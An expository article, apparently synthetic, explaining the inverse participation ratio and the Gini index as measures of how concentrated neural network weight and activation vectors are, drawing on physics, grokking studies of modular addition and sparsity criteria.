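# Inverse participation ratio and Gini index as measures of localisation in neural network representations

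## Representations, bases and what it means to be localised

The inverse participation ratio and the Gini index measure how unevenly the total of a list of numbers is spread across its entries. Both are high when a few entries make up almost all of the total and low when many entries have comparable shares. Physicists use the inverse participation ratio to describe waves that stay trapped in one part of a material, and economists use the Gini index to describe income inequality. Both are also used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, where most current work with them builds on papers from 2023.

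The difficulty is that the same trained weights can be written as several different lists, and one may look concentrated while another looks like noise.

### Vectors inside a network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights. A neuron with 100 inputs has 100 weights, which form a vector when taken in order.

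Other parts of a network yield vectors in the same way. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, begins with an embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a column of numbers. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer whose embedding matrix has 113 columns, one for each number the network can receive, with 128 entries in each column. Each row of the matrix is also a vector, with 113 entries that record how one of the 128 internal coordinates varies as the input runs from 0 to 112. Activations can also form vectors in either of these ways. One can record the activations of all 512 neurons in the network's middle layer for a single input, or the activation of a single neuron for every input.

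"Representation" here covers all of these, the weights as well as the activations by which a network encodes its inputs.

### Coefficients need a basis

A vector has numerical entries only relative to a basis, a set of directions that can be combined to make any vector in exactly one way. DSPRelated's *Derivation of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT)* gives the example of the vector (6, 2). In the usual basis, this is six steps along the first axis and two along the second. The same vector equals 4 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), so its coefficients are 4 and 2 in the basis made of those two diagonal directions.

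The diagonal directions are longer than one unit, so the coefficients 4 and 2 are misleading as sizes. Scaling both directions to length one changes the coefficients to about 5.66 and 2.83. Their squares add up to 40, as do the squares of 6 and 2. Changing between bases whose directions have unit length and are at right angles to each other redistributes the sum of squares among the coefficients without changing the total.

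For a neuron's weights the obvious basis is the one in which they sit in the computer's memory, one coefficient per input. Call it the position basis. The Fourier basis replaces positions with waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the index range. Smith (2007), in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, presents the discrete Fourier transform as exactly such a change of coordinates. To find how much of a given wave a vector contains, one multiplies the two together entry by entry and adds up the products. If the vector rises and falls in step with the wave, the products pile up; if not, they largely cancel. In symbols, for a vector with entries x₀ to x_{N−1},

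$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

where k counts the cycles. The complex exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, so each coefficient X_k is a complex number. Its absolute value gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the wave's starting point. Textbooks disagree about the factor in front: MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform 1* (2025) has 1/N, and others leave it out altogether. With 1/√N the transform is a pure rotation, and the sum of squares survives it.

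The amplitude of a coefficient is its absolute value, and its power is its amplitude squared. Both terms apply to coefficients in the position basis as well as the Fourier basis.

### A cosine and a spike

A cosine that completes one cycle over eight positions has entries of roughly 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The spike vector in this example has a 2 at position 3 and zeros elsewhere. Both vectors have a total power of 4, but that power is spread very differently across the entries in the two bases.

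| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, power by position | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine, power by frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spike, power by position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spike, power by frequency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the position basis, the cosine is non-zero at six of the eight positions, and no position holds more than a quarter of the power. In the Fourier basis, all the power is at one frequency. That frequency appears twice, at k = 1 and k = 7, because a cosine with seven cycles has the same values at the eight whole-number positions as a cosine with one. (MIT's lecture shows the same pattern for 64 positions, with equal coefficients at 1 and 63.) With real sines and cosines instead of complex exponentials, there is a single non-zero coefficient in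 place of the pair.

The spike, by contrast, occupies one position and contains every frequency in equal measure. Spikes at positions 3 and 5 differ only in the angles of their Fourier coefficients, so their power is the same at every frequency. The signal-processing textbook from Analog Devices plots the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients for spikes at different positions. Each spike produces a wave across the frequencies, and a spike at position 4 produces four cycles.

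A vector is localised in a basis if a few of its coefficients in that basis hold most of the power, and delocalised if the power is spread over many. The cosine is localised in one basis and delocalised in the other, so calling it "localised" is meaningless unless we name the basis. A regular pattern is not always localised in the Fourier basis. In an example from MIT's lecture, a cosine completes one and a half cycles in 64 positions, and its transform has large coefficients at many frequencies because every wave in the basis completes a whole number of cycles.

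Many vectors are localised in neither basis. Vectors of independent random numbers are the important example, because networks start with random weights. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) applied the physicists' vocabulary to this setting. Its Fourier-transformed weights are delocalised at the start of training, with roughly equal values at every frequency. If the weights become periodic, their Fourier transform becomes localised, with values near zero at all but a few frequencies. Random coefficients vary around their average, so even an untrained network scores a little above the minimum that a perfectly even vector would get.

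Gromov's "localized" means much the same as "sparse in the Fourier basis", the phrase Nanda and colleagues use to describe the embedding matrix.

### Modular addition

Much of the evidence about these measures comes from one small task, modular addition. The network receives two integers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and has to pick out (a + b) mod p from the p possible answers. This is the ordinary sum, minus p if the sum is p or more. With p = 113, for example, 100 and 20 give 7. There are only p² possible inputs, or 12,769 for p = 113, so a researcher can train on some and test on all the rest.

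The inputs are normally one-hot vectors. The number 5 becomes a list of p entries with a 1 in the place for 5 and zeros elsewhere, which is a spike in the position basis. Gromov's network has 2p inputs, for two such vectors joined end to end, and p outputs. Any two distinct one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't encode that 5 is next to 6, or that 112 is next to 0 modulo 113. If the trained weights vary smoothly around the cycle from 0 to p − 1 and back to 0, the network learned that order during training.

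One-hot coding also makes the weights easy to read, because multiplying a one-hot vector by a neuron's weights selects one weight. The neuron's p weights for the first number therefore form a table of its responses to 0, 1, 2, ..., p − 1, which can be plotted as a curve and inspected for waves. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) treats every neuron in its two-layer network this way, using three vectors per neuron: its weights for the first number, its weights for the second, and its outgoing weights to the p answers. The Fourier basis suits these vectors because the numbers wrap around from p − 1 to 0, and a wave with a whole number of cycles joins up with itself at that point.

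### Grokking

Networks trained on this kind of task often fit their training examples early, fail on unseen examples for a long time, and then begin to get them right with no change in the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named this effect in *Grokking*. Their best-known run is on division modulo 97, with half of the possible questions in the training set. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps, while accuracy on the other half barely changed until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

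The delay depends heavily on how much data the network gets. On another of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that with 25 to 30 per cent of the table available, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the two curves rise together and grokking does not occur.

The role of regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a network from merely memorising, is less settled. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their transformers unless they used weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or something similar. Gromov saw it in a simpler network trained by plain gradient descent without regularisation, and the million-step run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay either. So regularisation can hardly be a general requirement, though it tends to make grokking happen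 sooner and with less data.

Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, in *Omnigrok* (2022), produced a weaker form of it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using a somewhat non-standard set-up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical models without neurons. Research continues on whether grokking changes training dynamics, for instance in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026).

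The long flat stretch is the part that matters for studying localisation. Test accuracy barely moves during those thousands of steps, so nobody could tell from accuracy alone whether a network is on its way to a general solution or stuck.

### Why researchers want a single number

Power and colleagues looked for structure by eye, projecting the output weights of a network trained on modular addition into two dimensions, and found the numbers arranged along a recognisable line. Such plots are persuasive, but inspecting them by eye does not scale. A layer of 500 neurons with three weight vectors each gives 1,500 curves to inspect, and studying training means inspecting them again at every saved checkpoint.

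A concentration score reduces each curve to one value, which can then be plotted against time. Nanda and colleagues use the term "progress measure", from earlier work by Barak and colleagues, for a quantity that changes smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and is causally linked to it. Researchers are still looking for such measures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the search a section in its survey of the field. A rising concentration score means that power is gathering in fewer coefficients, but showing that the network relies on them takes a further experiment, such as deleting those coefficients and measuring the damage.

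The score still has a practical advantage. Nanda and colleagues could compute their two main progress measures only after reverse-engineering the finished network to identify the particular frequencies it uses. A concentration score requires the right basis, but it can show that a few frequencies have come to dominate without anyone first identifying them.

The same score can rank the neurons within a single network. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on data that included deliberately wrong answers, and used the inverse participation ratio of each neuron's weights to separate the neurons that follow the rule of addition from those that memorise the errors. The ratio can therefore be used to choose which neurons to examine or remove. Gromov averaged it over the neurons in a layer to get one figure for the whole layer. The average is easy to plot over the course of training, but it loses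 the differences between neurons that Doshi and colleagues relied on.

### Two other uses of the word

Interpretability researchers also use "localisation" to mean finding where a model stores a fact, such as which city is a country's capital. Barez and colleagues list this work under "Knowledge Localisation", and its main application is knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by altering the part of the model that holds it. This search identifies particular layers or neurons, whereas the inverse participation ratio and the Gini index measure only how concentrated a vector is. Each gives the same value whether the power is in coefficient 3 or coefficient 90.

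Localisation can also be confused with low dimension. Running a thousand inputs through a network and recording the activation vector for each gives a thousand points in a space with one axis per neuron. These points may lie close to a line or a plane. The standard tool for checking this is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points spread most. Barez and colleagues trace its use on the hidden states of neural networks back to Elman's work in 1991.

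Low dimension is a property of a whole cloud of vectors, while localisation is a property of one vector in one basis, and neither implies the other. If all the neurons in a layer always fire equally, but more strongly for some inputs than for others, the cloud is a line, yet every vector in it spreads its power evenly over all the neurons. Conversely, the p one-hot vectors of modular addition are each perfectly localised in the position basis, but together they span all p dimensions.

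## The inverse participation ratio

### Counting the atoms that take part

A vibration in a solid can move every atom or only a few. In a perfect crystal, vibrations resemble regular waves that run through the whole sample. Glass lacks a crystal's regular structure, and Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed its vibrations from models of its atomic structure. They found that most of the vibrations were less extended than a crystal's, and that localisation was strongest at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. Non-bridging oxygen atoms, which have a bond on only one side, added a band of highly localised vibrations.

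Sorting vibrations in this way requires a number for each one. Clark and Del Maestro (2015), in *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian*, credit Bell and Dean with the participation ratio, the fraction of atoms that take part in a vibration. It equals 1 if all N atoms move equally and 1/N if only one moves.

The same question arises for an electron in a solid, which behaves as a wave. The square of the wave's amplitude at a site gives the probability of finding the electron there. In 1958 Philip Anderson proposed a model in which an electron hops between sites with random energies. *Localization*, a review by Kramer and MacKinnon (1993), explains that repeated scattering can make the waves interfere and cancel everywhere except in one region. The electron stays there even if it has enough energy to pass over every barrier. These localised states carry no current, so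 a material with only such states near the relevant energy is an insulator at absolute zero. The mobility edge is the energy that separates localised from extended states.

Visscher applied an equivalent of the participation ratio to Anderson's model in 1972. The inverse had become a standard quantity in localisation theory by 1980, when Wegner calculated how it and related averages change near the mobility edge in *Inverse participation ratio in 2+ε dimensions*. *Quantum Statistics and Structural Topology Govern Thermal Transport* (2026) still puts the inverse participation ratio to its original use, separating localised vibrations in a disordered, one-atom-thick sheet of carbon from those that extend across it.

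### Definition and range

For a vector with coefficients c₁ to c_N in a stated basis, the inverse participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}$$

with absolute values in place of the coefficients if they are complex. Physicists often write only the numerator, because the squares in a quantum state already add up to 1. A network's weights have no such normalisation and need the full form, which also appears in *Heat transport and phonon localization in mass-disordered harmonic crystals* (2009). Doubling every coefficient multiplies the top and the bottom by 16, so the overall size of the vector has no effect.

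The formula is easier to work with in terms of each coefficient's share of the total power. The share p_i is the square of coefficient i divided by the sum of all the squares. The shares add up to 1, and the IPR is the sum of their squares.

The upper limit follows because no share exceeds 1, so squaring a share never makes it larger. The squares therefore add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only when one coefficient has all the power. For the lower limit, compare each share with the even share 1/N. Expanding the squared differences and adding them up gives

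$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \sum_i \left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2$$

The last sum cannot be negative, so the IPR is at least 1/N, and it equals 1/N when all the shares are the same. Otherwise, it exceeds 1/N by the total squared departure of the shares from an even spread.

Between the two limits, if k coefficients are equal in size and the rest are zero, each of the k has a share of 1/k and the score is k × (1/k)² = 1/k. Four equal coefficients, for example, give a score of 0.25. The reciprocal of any score, called the participation number, is the effective number of coefficients, which need not be whole. For an electron wave, Kramer and MacKinnon interpret this number as the volume that the wave occupies.

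Take the vector (4, 2, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose total power is 25.

| Coefficient | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | each of the four zeros | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Share of power | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Share squared | 0.4096 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.4624 |

The IPR is 0.4624 and the participation number is about 2.16. Four coefficients are non-zero, but they are so unequal that they count as little more than two.

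The eight-entry cosine from the discussion of bases has an inverse participation ratio of 0.1875 in the position basis, or an effective 5.3 positions, and 0.5 in the basis of complex exponentials. The spike from the same discussion has a ratio of 1 in the position basis and 0.125 in the basis of complex exponentials.

The cosine's inverse participation ratio of 0.5 depends on treating its two Fourier coefficients, at k = 1 and k = 7, as separate entries. Adding their powers first would give 1. Physicists face the same choice with vibrations, because each atom can move in three directions. *Quantum Statistics and Structural Topology Govern Thermal Transport* adds the squares for the three directions before squaring again, which makes the result a count of atoms. Without that step, a single atom moving diagonally would score as low as 1/3.

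Conventions differ between papers, and some of the names are confusingly close.

| Quantity | Formula | One coefficient has all the power | All N are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse participation ratio | Σc⁴ / (Σc²)² | 1 | 1/N |
| Participation number | (Σc²)² / Σc⁴ | 1 | N |
| Participation ratio as a fraction | (Σc²)² / (N Σc⁴) | 1/N | 1 |
| Inverse participation ratio in Clark and Del Maestro | N Σc⁴ / (Σc²)² | N | 1 |

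### Other orders

Squaring the shares is one choice among many. The IPR of order r raises each share to the power r, and Doshi and colleagues write it as a ratio of norms:

$$\mathrm{IPR}_r = \sum_i p_i^r = \left(\frac{\lVert c\rVert_{2r}}{\lVert c\rVert_2}\right)^{2r}$$

Here ‖c‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the coefficients' absolute values. Setting r = 2 gives the ordinary IPR. Setting r = 1 gives the sum of the shares, which is 1 for every vector, so 2 is the lowest whole-number order that carries information. With k equal coefficients, the result is k × (1/k)ʳ, or 1/kʳ⁻¹. The IPR of order r therefore ranges from 1/Nʳ⁻¹ to 1. *Disorder perturbed Flat Bands I* (2017) gives the same range for electron waves.

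Scores of different orders are not directly comparable, but each can be converted into an effective number of coefficients, which is the number of equal coefficients that would produce the same score. In the worked example, the effective number is 2.16 for order 2 and 1.92 for order 3. As the order increases further, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is 1.56 here. Higher orders give less weight to small coefficients.

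Gromov defines the measure for any r but plots it for r = 2, and Doshi and colleagues also use r = 2. This choice is a convention from physics, and no property of neural networks favours it over other values.

### The chance that two draws agree

If coefficient i is drawn with probability p_i, the IPR is the probability that two independent draws give the same coefficient. Both draws give coefficient i with probability p_i × p_i, and the IPR is the sum of these probabilities over all coefficients. In the worked example, the two draws match about 46 per cent of the time. The IPR of order r is the probability that r draws all match, so order 1 always gives 1 because there is only one draw.

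Electrons provide a physical version of the lottery. Kramer and MacKinnon, citing Thouless (1974) among others, relate the IPR to the probability that a particle will be back at its starting site after an unlimited time. Suppose the particle starts at site j and no two states have exactly the same energy. The chance that it is in a given state is that state's share of power at j, and the long-run chance of finding a particle in that state at j is the same share. The average IPR of the states is the product of these two chances, summed over all states and averaged over starting sites. Weaire and Williams (1977) used a link of this kind in *The Anderson localization problem. I. A new numerical approach*. They followed a randomly chosen wave through time and obtained the average IPR efficiently for lattices of one to four dimensions.

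Several fields arrived at the sum of squared shares independently. Ecologists call it the Simpson index and interpret it as the chance that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species. Economists call it the Herfindahl index and apply it to firms' market shares. Competition authorities usually express the shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In both fields, the shares come straight from counts or sales. In a neural network they are shares of power, so the coefficients are squared once to get the shares and again to get the index. Applying the Herfindahl formula to the amplitudes instead would give a lower score unless all the non-zero amplitudes were equal.

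Information theory has an equivalent in the Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how unpredictable a draw is. The member of order 2 is H₂ = −ln Σp_i², so

$$\mathrm{IPR} = e^{-H_2}$$

and the participation number is e raised to the power H₂. The more familiar Shannon entropy is the member of order 1. It is about 1.00 for the worked example, which corresponds to an effective 2.72 coefficients instead of 2.16. The two always agree when the non-zero shares are equal. Otherwise the Shannon version gives the larger number, because small shares count for more in it.

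The remaining identity is statistical. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of their average second power. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean gives

$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2} = N \cdot \mathrm{IPR}$$

Clark and Del Maestro use this version, and *From Spectra to Localized Networks* (2018) also notes the resemblance to the fourth moment in statistics. Normally distributed numbers with mean zero have a kurtosis of 3, which is why long random vectors have an IPR near 3/N rather than 1/N. Clark and Del Maestro computed the eigenvectors of thousands of random networks in which every node has the same number of connections. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values on the nodes that a matrix describing the connections rescales without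 otherwise changing. The average of N·IPR approached 3 as the networks grew, whatever the number of connections per node.

### Testing with larger and larger systems

An IPR of 0.01 in a sample of 1,000 sites means that the electron effectively occupies 100 of them. This value alone doesn't show whether the electron is trapped in a region of about that size or is in an extended state with an uneven amplitude, which would effectively occupy a tenth of the sites in a sample of any size.

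Physicists distinguish trapped states from extended ones by enlarging the sample. If the state is trapped, the effective number of sites stays at about 100 and the IPR stays near 0.01. If the state is extended, the number grows in proportion to the sample and the IPR falls as 1/N. *Character of eigenstates of the 3D disordered Anderson Hamiltonian* (2008) reports that, in a cube of side L, the IPR falls as 1/L³ for conducting states and is roughly constant for localised ones. At the transition, it falls as L to the power −1.28. Doubling the side would therefore divide the IPR by 8 in a conductor and by about 2.4 at the transition, but barely change it in an insulator.

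The exponent of 1.28 acts as a dimension. A state at the transition is not confined to one place, but it fills space more thinly than a solid block. Other orders of the IPR can give exponents that do not follow from the order-2 exponent, and Kramer and MacKinnon call such states multifractal. Physicists keep the general order r mainly because no single order describes how the wave is distributed.

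### From physical networks to neural networks

Network scientists use the IPR to detect a problem with a common way of ranking the nodes of a network, such as people linked by friendship. The method gives a node a high score if its neighbours also score highly, and the scores form the principal eigenvector of the table of connections. In some networks, much of this vector's weight falls on one highly connected node, or hub, which makes the ranking a poor guide to the importance of the other nodes. *Localization and centrality in networks* (2014) demonstrates this in model networks of a million nodes, where the vector is delocalised when the hub has 70 connections and localised when it has 120. In the limit of large networks, the IPR changes from zero to a positive value at the transition.

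Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, applied the physicists' test to networks with a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones. They generated at least 100 networks for each setting, over a wide range of sizes N, and fitted the average IPR to N^−α. An α of 1 means the eigenvector is delocalised, 0 means it is localised on a fixed number of nodes, and anything in between means it is localised on a group that grows more slowly than the network.

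Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found an α below 1/2 in the most unequal of these networks, where earlier work had concluded that the vector is delocalised. More than half of the vector's weight sat on a densely connected core, which made up a smaller fraction of the nodes in larger networks. In one of their settings, the core's size should grow as N to the power 0.45, so a network with 100 times as many nodes has a core only about eight times as large. The IPR of such a vector tends to zero, so a researcher with a single large network could easily mistake the small value for delocalisation.

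Even testing a range of network sizes can mislead if the largest is too small. In networks with slightly less extreme inequality, the hub had little of the weight below a million nodes and dominated only above ten million.

Gromov's 2023 study of modular arithmetic cites Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, along with a physics textbook, as precedents for the measure, but does not apply the scaling test. A trained network has a fixed number of inputs and neurons, so each of its weight vectors has one length and gives only one point on the curve of inverse participation ratio against length that the test requires. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano warn that any verdict on a single network "involves some degree of arbitrariness", which applies equally to a single trained model.

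In modular addition, one could approximate the test by training separate networks for several values of p. If the weights are pure waves, the IPR in the Fourier basis should be the same for every p, while for random weights it should fall roughly as 1/p. However, each network might learn a different solution. For a large language model, repeating the training at several widths takes a lot of compute, and the neurons of the wider model may not correspond to those of the narrower one.

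IPRs can still be compared between vectors of equal length, as has been done in network science. *Spectra of "Real-World" Graphs* compares three kinds of random network, each with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 connections, and finds that the IPRs of a few eigenvectors are enough to tell them apart. Because N is the same for all three, so is the minimum IPR, 1/N. The minimum is also the same when comparing one network at different stages of training, or the neurons in one layer. A trained vector with an IPR of 0.3 is more concentrated than an untrained one of the same length with an IPR of 0.03, but neither value is enough to establish whether the vector is "localised" in the physicists' sense.

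### The participation ratio of covariance eigenvalues

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use a similar formula, under almost the same name, to estimate the dimension of a cloud of activation vectors. They begin with the covariance matrix C, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together over many inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions, the ones that principal component analysis finds. The participation ratio of the cloud is

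$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This is a participation number computed from each principal direction's share of the variance instead of each coefficient's share of the power. It is 1 if the cloud lies along a line and N if it spreads equally in all N directions.

D does not change under rotation, because rotating the whole cloud changes the points' coordinates but not the cloud's length, width or depth. D cannot show whether individual neurons have special roles, since it has the same value after a rotation that mixes all the neurons together. The IPR does change under rotation. For example, the cosine's IPR goes from 0.1875 to 0.5 when the basis changes.

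D measures dimension and the IPR measures localisation, as the two earlier examples show. For a layer of 500 neurons that always fire equally, D is 1, and every activation vector has the lowest possible IPR, 1/500. The p one-hot vectors of modular addition each have the highest possible IPR, 1. Their cloud has p − 1 equal variances and one of zero, so D is p − 1, the maximum for p points. When a paper reports the "participation ratio" of a layer's activations without a formula, the term often refers to D. A high value then indicates many dimensions, but doesn't show whether activity is concentrated on a few neurons.

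### Order and large coefficients

The IPR does not depend on the order of the coefficients. Two equal peaks give 0.5 whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the vector. In the Fourier basis, peaks at frequencies 5 and 6 may come from a single wave with a frequency between them, while peaks at 5 and 40 suggest two separate waves. In the pixel basis, a compact patch of 20 equal pixels has the same IPR as 20 equal pixels scattered over the image. Showing that a neuron responds to one region of an image therefore requires a second measure that accounts for distance.

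Physicists know this limitation from electron waves. Kramer and MacKinnon distinguish the diameter of a state, which they estimate from its participation number, from the distance over which its amplitude decays at the edges. Some states with energies near the edge of the allowed range have a large diameter but fade out over a very short distance.

The largest coefficients also dominate the score. In the worked example, the coefficient 4 has 64 per cent of the power but contributes 89 per cent of the IPR. In general, the IPR is never more than the largest share and never less than its square, so when the IPR is 0.25, the largest share can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. Four equal coefficients give the lower end of that range. A vector with half its power in one coefficient and the other half spread evenly over 1,000 more is near the upper end, with an IPR of 0.25025. Both have a participation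 number of about 4, so a participation number of 4 does not always mean that a vector has four frequencies.

Raising the order can reverse a comparison. Suppose the large coefficient has 48 per cent of the power instead of half. At order 2 this vector scores 0.231 and the four equal coefficients score 0.25, so the four equal ones appear more concentrated. At order 3 the scores are 0.111 and 0.063, so the vector with the large coefficient appears more concentrated.

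The low weight on small coefficients is useful for trained networks, whose waves usually sit on a background of faint noise. This noise hardly affects the IPR as long as its total power is small. But the IPR also barely depends on how many coefficients the background covers. Spreading the second vector's other half over 2,000 coefficients instead of 1,000 lowers the IPR only from 0.25025 to about 0.2501. Adding coefficients that are exactly zero doesn't change the IPR, although one of six criteria that signal-processing researchers have proposed for sparsity measures requires the score to rise in that case.

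## The Gini index and how it differs from the inverse participation ratio

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures of how concentrated a signal is against six criteria, one of which is that appending zeros to the signal should raise the score. Only the Gini index meets all six, so the paper recommends it.

### From incomes to coefficients

The Gini index measures how unequally wealth is distributed. It is based on the Lorenz curve, proposed by the economist Max Lorenz in 1905, which plots the share of all wealth that belongs to the poorest 10 per cent of a population, the poorest 20 per cent and so on up to everyone. If everyone is equally wealthy, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between them. According to Kleiber's *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics* (2005),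 English-language interest in the curve grew substantially only in the early 1970s, after Atkinson related it to social welfare and Gastwirth gave a simple definition for fairly general distributions.

For a vector, the amplitudes of the coefficients take the place of wealth. Hurley and Rickard plot the curve for (1, 1, 2, 3, 10), whose entries add up to 17. The smallest entry makes up 6 per cent of the total, the smallest two 12 per cent, the smallest three 24 per cent and the smallest four 41 per cent. The last entry brings the curve to 100 per cent.

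Their formula gets the area from a sorted sum:

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|c|_{(k)}}{\sum_i |c_i|}\left(\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

Here |c|₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest amplitude. The bracketed term is a weight that depends only on the coefficient's rank, falling from near 1 for the smallest coefficient to near 0 for the largest.

| Amplitude, smallest first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Sum |
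|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Amplitude × weight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The Gini index is 1 − 2 × 4.5/17, which is 8/17 or about 0.47.

An equivalent formula needs no sorting. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, write the index for non-negative values w₁ to w_N as

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2N \sum_i w_i}$$

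The Gini index is the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen coefficients, divided by twice the average coefficient. Each coefficient is equally likely to be chosen, whereas the two random draws in the IPR mostly land on large coefficients. If 95 out of 100 coefficients are background noise, about 90 per cent of the pairs in the Gini index compare two noise coefficients.

The index is 0 if all amplitudes are equal and 1 − 1/N if only one is non-zero, so (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) scores 0.8. Some papers normalise it differently. For example, *Multipartite quantum systems* (2021) divides by N + 1 instead of N, which would lower that score to 0.67. Other formulas look different but give the same values as Hurley and Rickard's, including those in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026).

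### Six criteria

The first four criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on incomes. Rickard and Fallon added the other two in a 2004 paper on the Gini index of speech. The table gives both measures' scores before and after each change, with the Gini index computed from amplitudes.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example | IPR | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving some amplitude from a larger coefficient to a smaller one lowers the score | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 3, 4) | 0.577 → 0.420 | 0.472 → 0.361 |
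| Scaling | Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number has no effect | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 6, 10) | 0.577 → 0.577 | 0.472 → 0.472 |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every coefficient lowers the score | (1, 3, 5) → (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | 0.577 → 0.534 | 0.296 → 0.254 |
| Cloning | Joining the vector to a copy of itself has no effect | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | 0.577 → 0.289 | 0.472 → 0.472 |
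| Bill Gates | Once a coefficient is large enough, making it larger raises the score | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 1, 3, 20) | 0.577 → 0.952 | 0.472 → 0.646 |
| Babies | Appending zeros raises the score | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | 0.577 → 0.577 | 0.472 → 0.648 |

A Robin Hood transfer must be less than half the gap between the two coefficients, so that the larger one stays larger. Rising Tide excludes vectors whose coefficients are all equal. The examples are Hurley and Rickard's, except for the cloned vector. Theirs leaves out the second 3 and the second 5, so it isn't a true copy.

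Hurley and Rickard's list includes the inverse participation ratio (IPR) as κ₄, though they call it kurtosis rather than IPR. Its formula is Σc⁴/(Σc²)², without the factor of N that would make it a kurtosis. κ₄ satisfies Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates but fails Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies. The table shows the Cloning and Babies failures. In the Robin Hood example the IPR falls as it should, and the failure appears only with other vectors.

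The six criteria are not independent. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning guarantees Babies. To prove the Babies result, they start with N + 1 copies of a vector of length N and distribute the contents of one copy among the others, in proportion to what each coefficient already has. These are Robin Hood transfers in reverse, so the score rises. The result is N enlarged copies and N zeros, which by Scaling and Cloning has the same score as one original copy with a single zero appended. Counting the criteria a measure satisfies can therefore credit it twice for Cloning.

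### Transfers of amplitude and transfers of power

In the Robin Hood counter-example for κ₄, moving 0.01 from the middle coefficient of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest gives (0.31, 0.99, 2). This raises the IPR from 0.6565 to 0.6586, although the coefficients have become more equal.

The reason is that the transfer changes the total power. Two amplitudes with a fixed sum have less power the closer they are to each other, so the total drops from 5.09 to 5.076. The largest coefficient still has a power of 4, and its share of the total goes up from 78.6 to 78.8 per cent. Differentiating the IPR gives the general condition. A small transfer from cᵢ to a smaller cⱼ raises the score whenever

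$$c_i^2 + c_i c_j + c_j^2 < \frac{\sum_k c_k^4}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

In the counter-example the left side is 1.39 and the right side is 3.34. The condition holds when both coefficients are small compared with the peaks. This is common in trained networks, where a few strong frequencies stand above a noisy background. Evening out that background can then raise the IPR.

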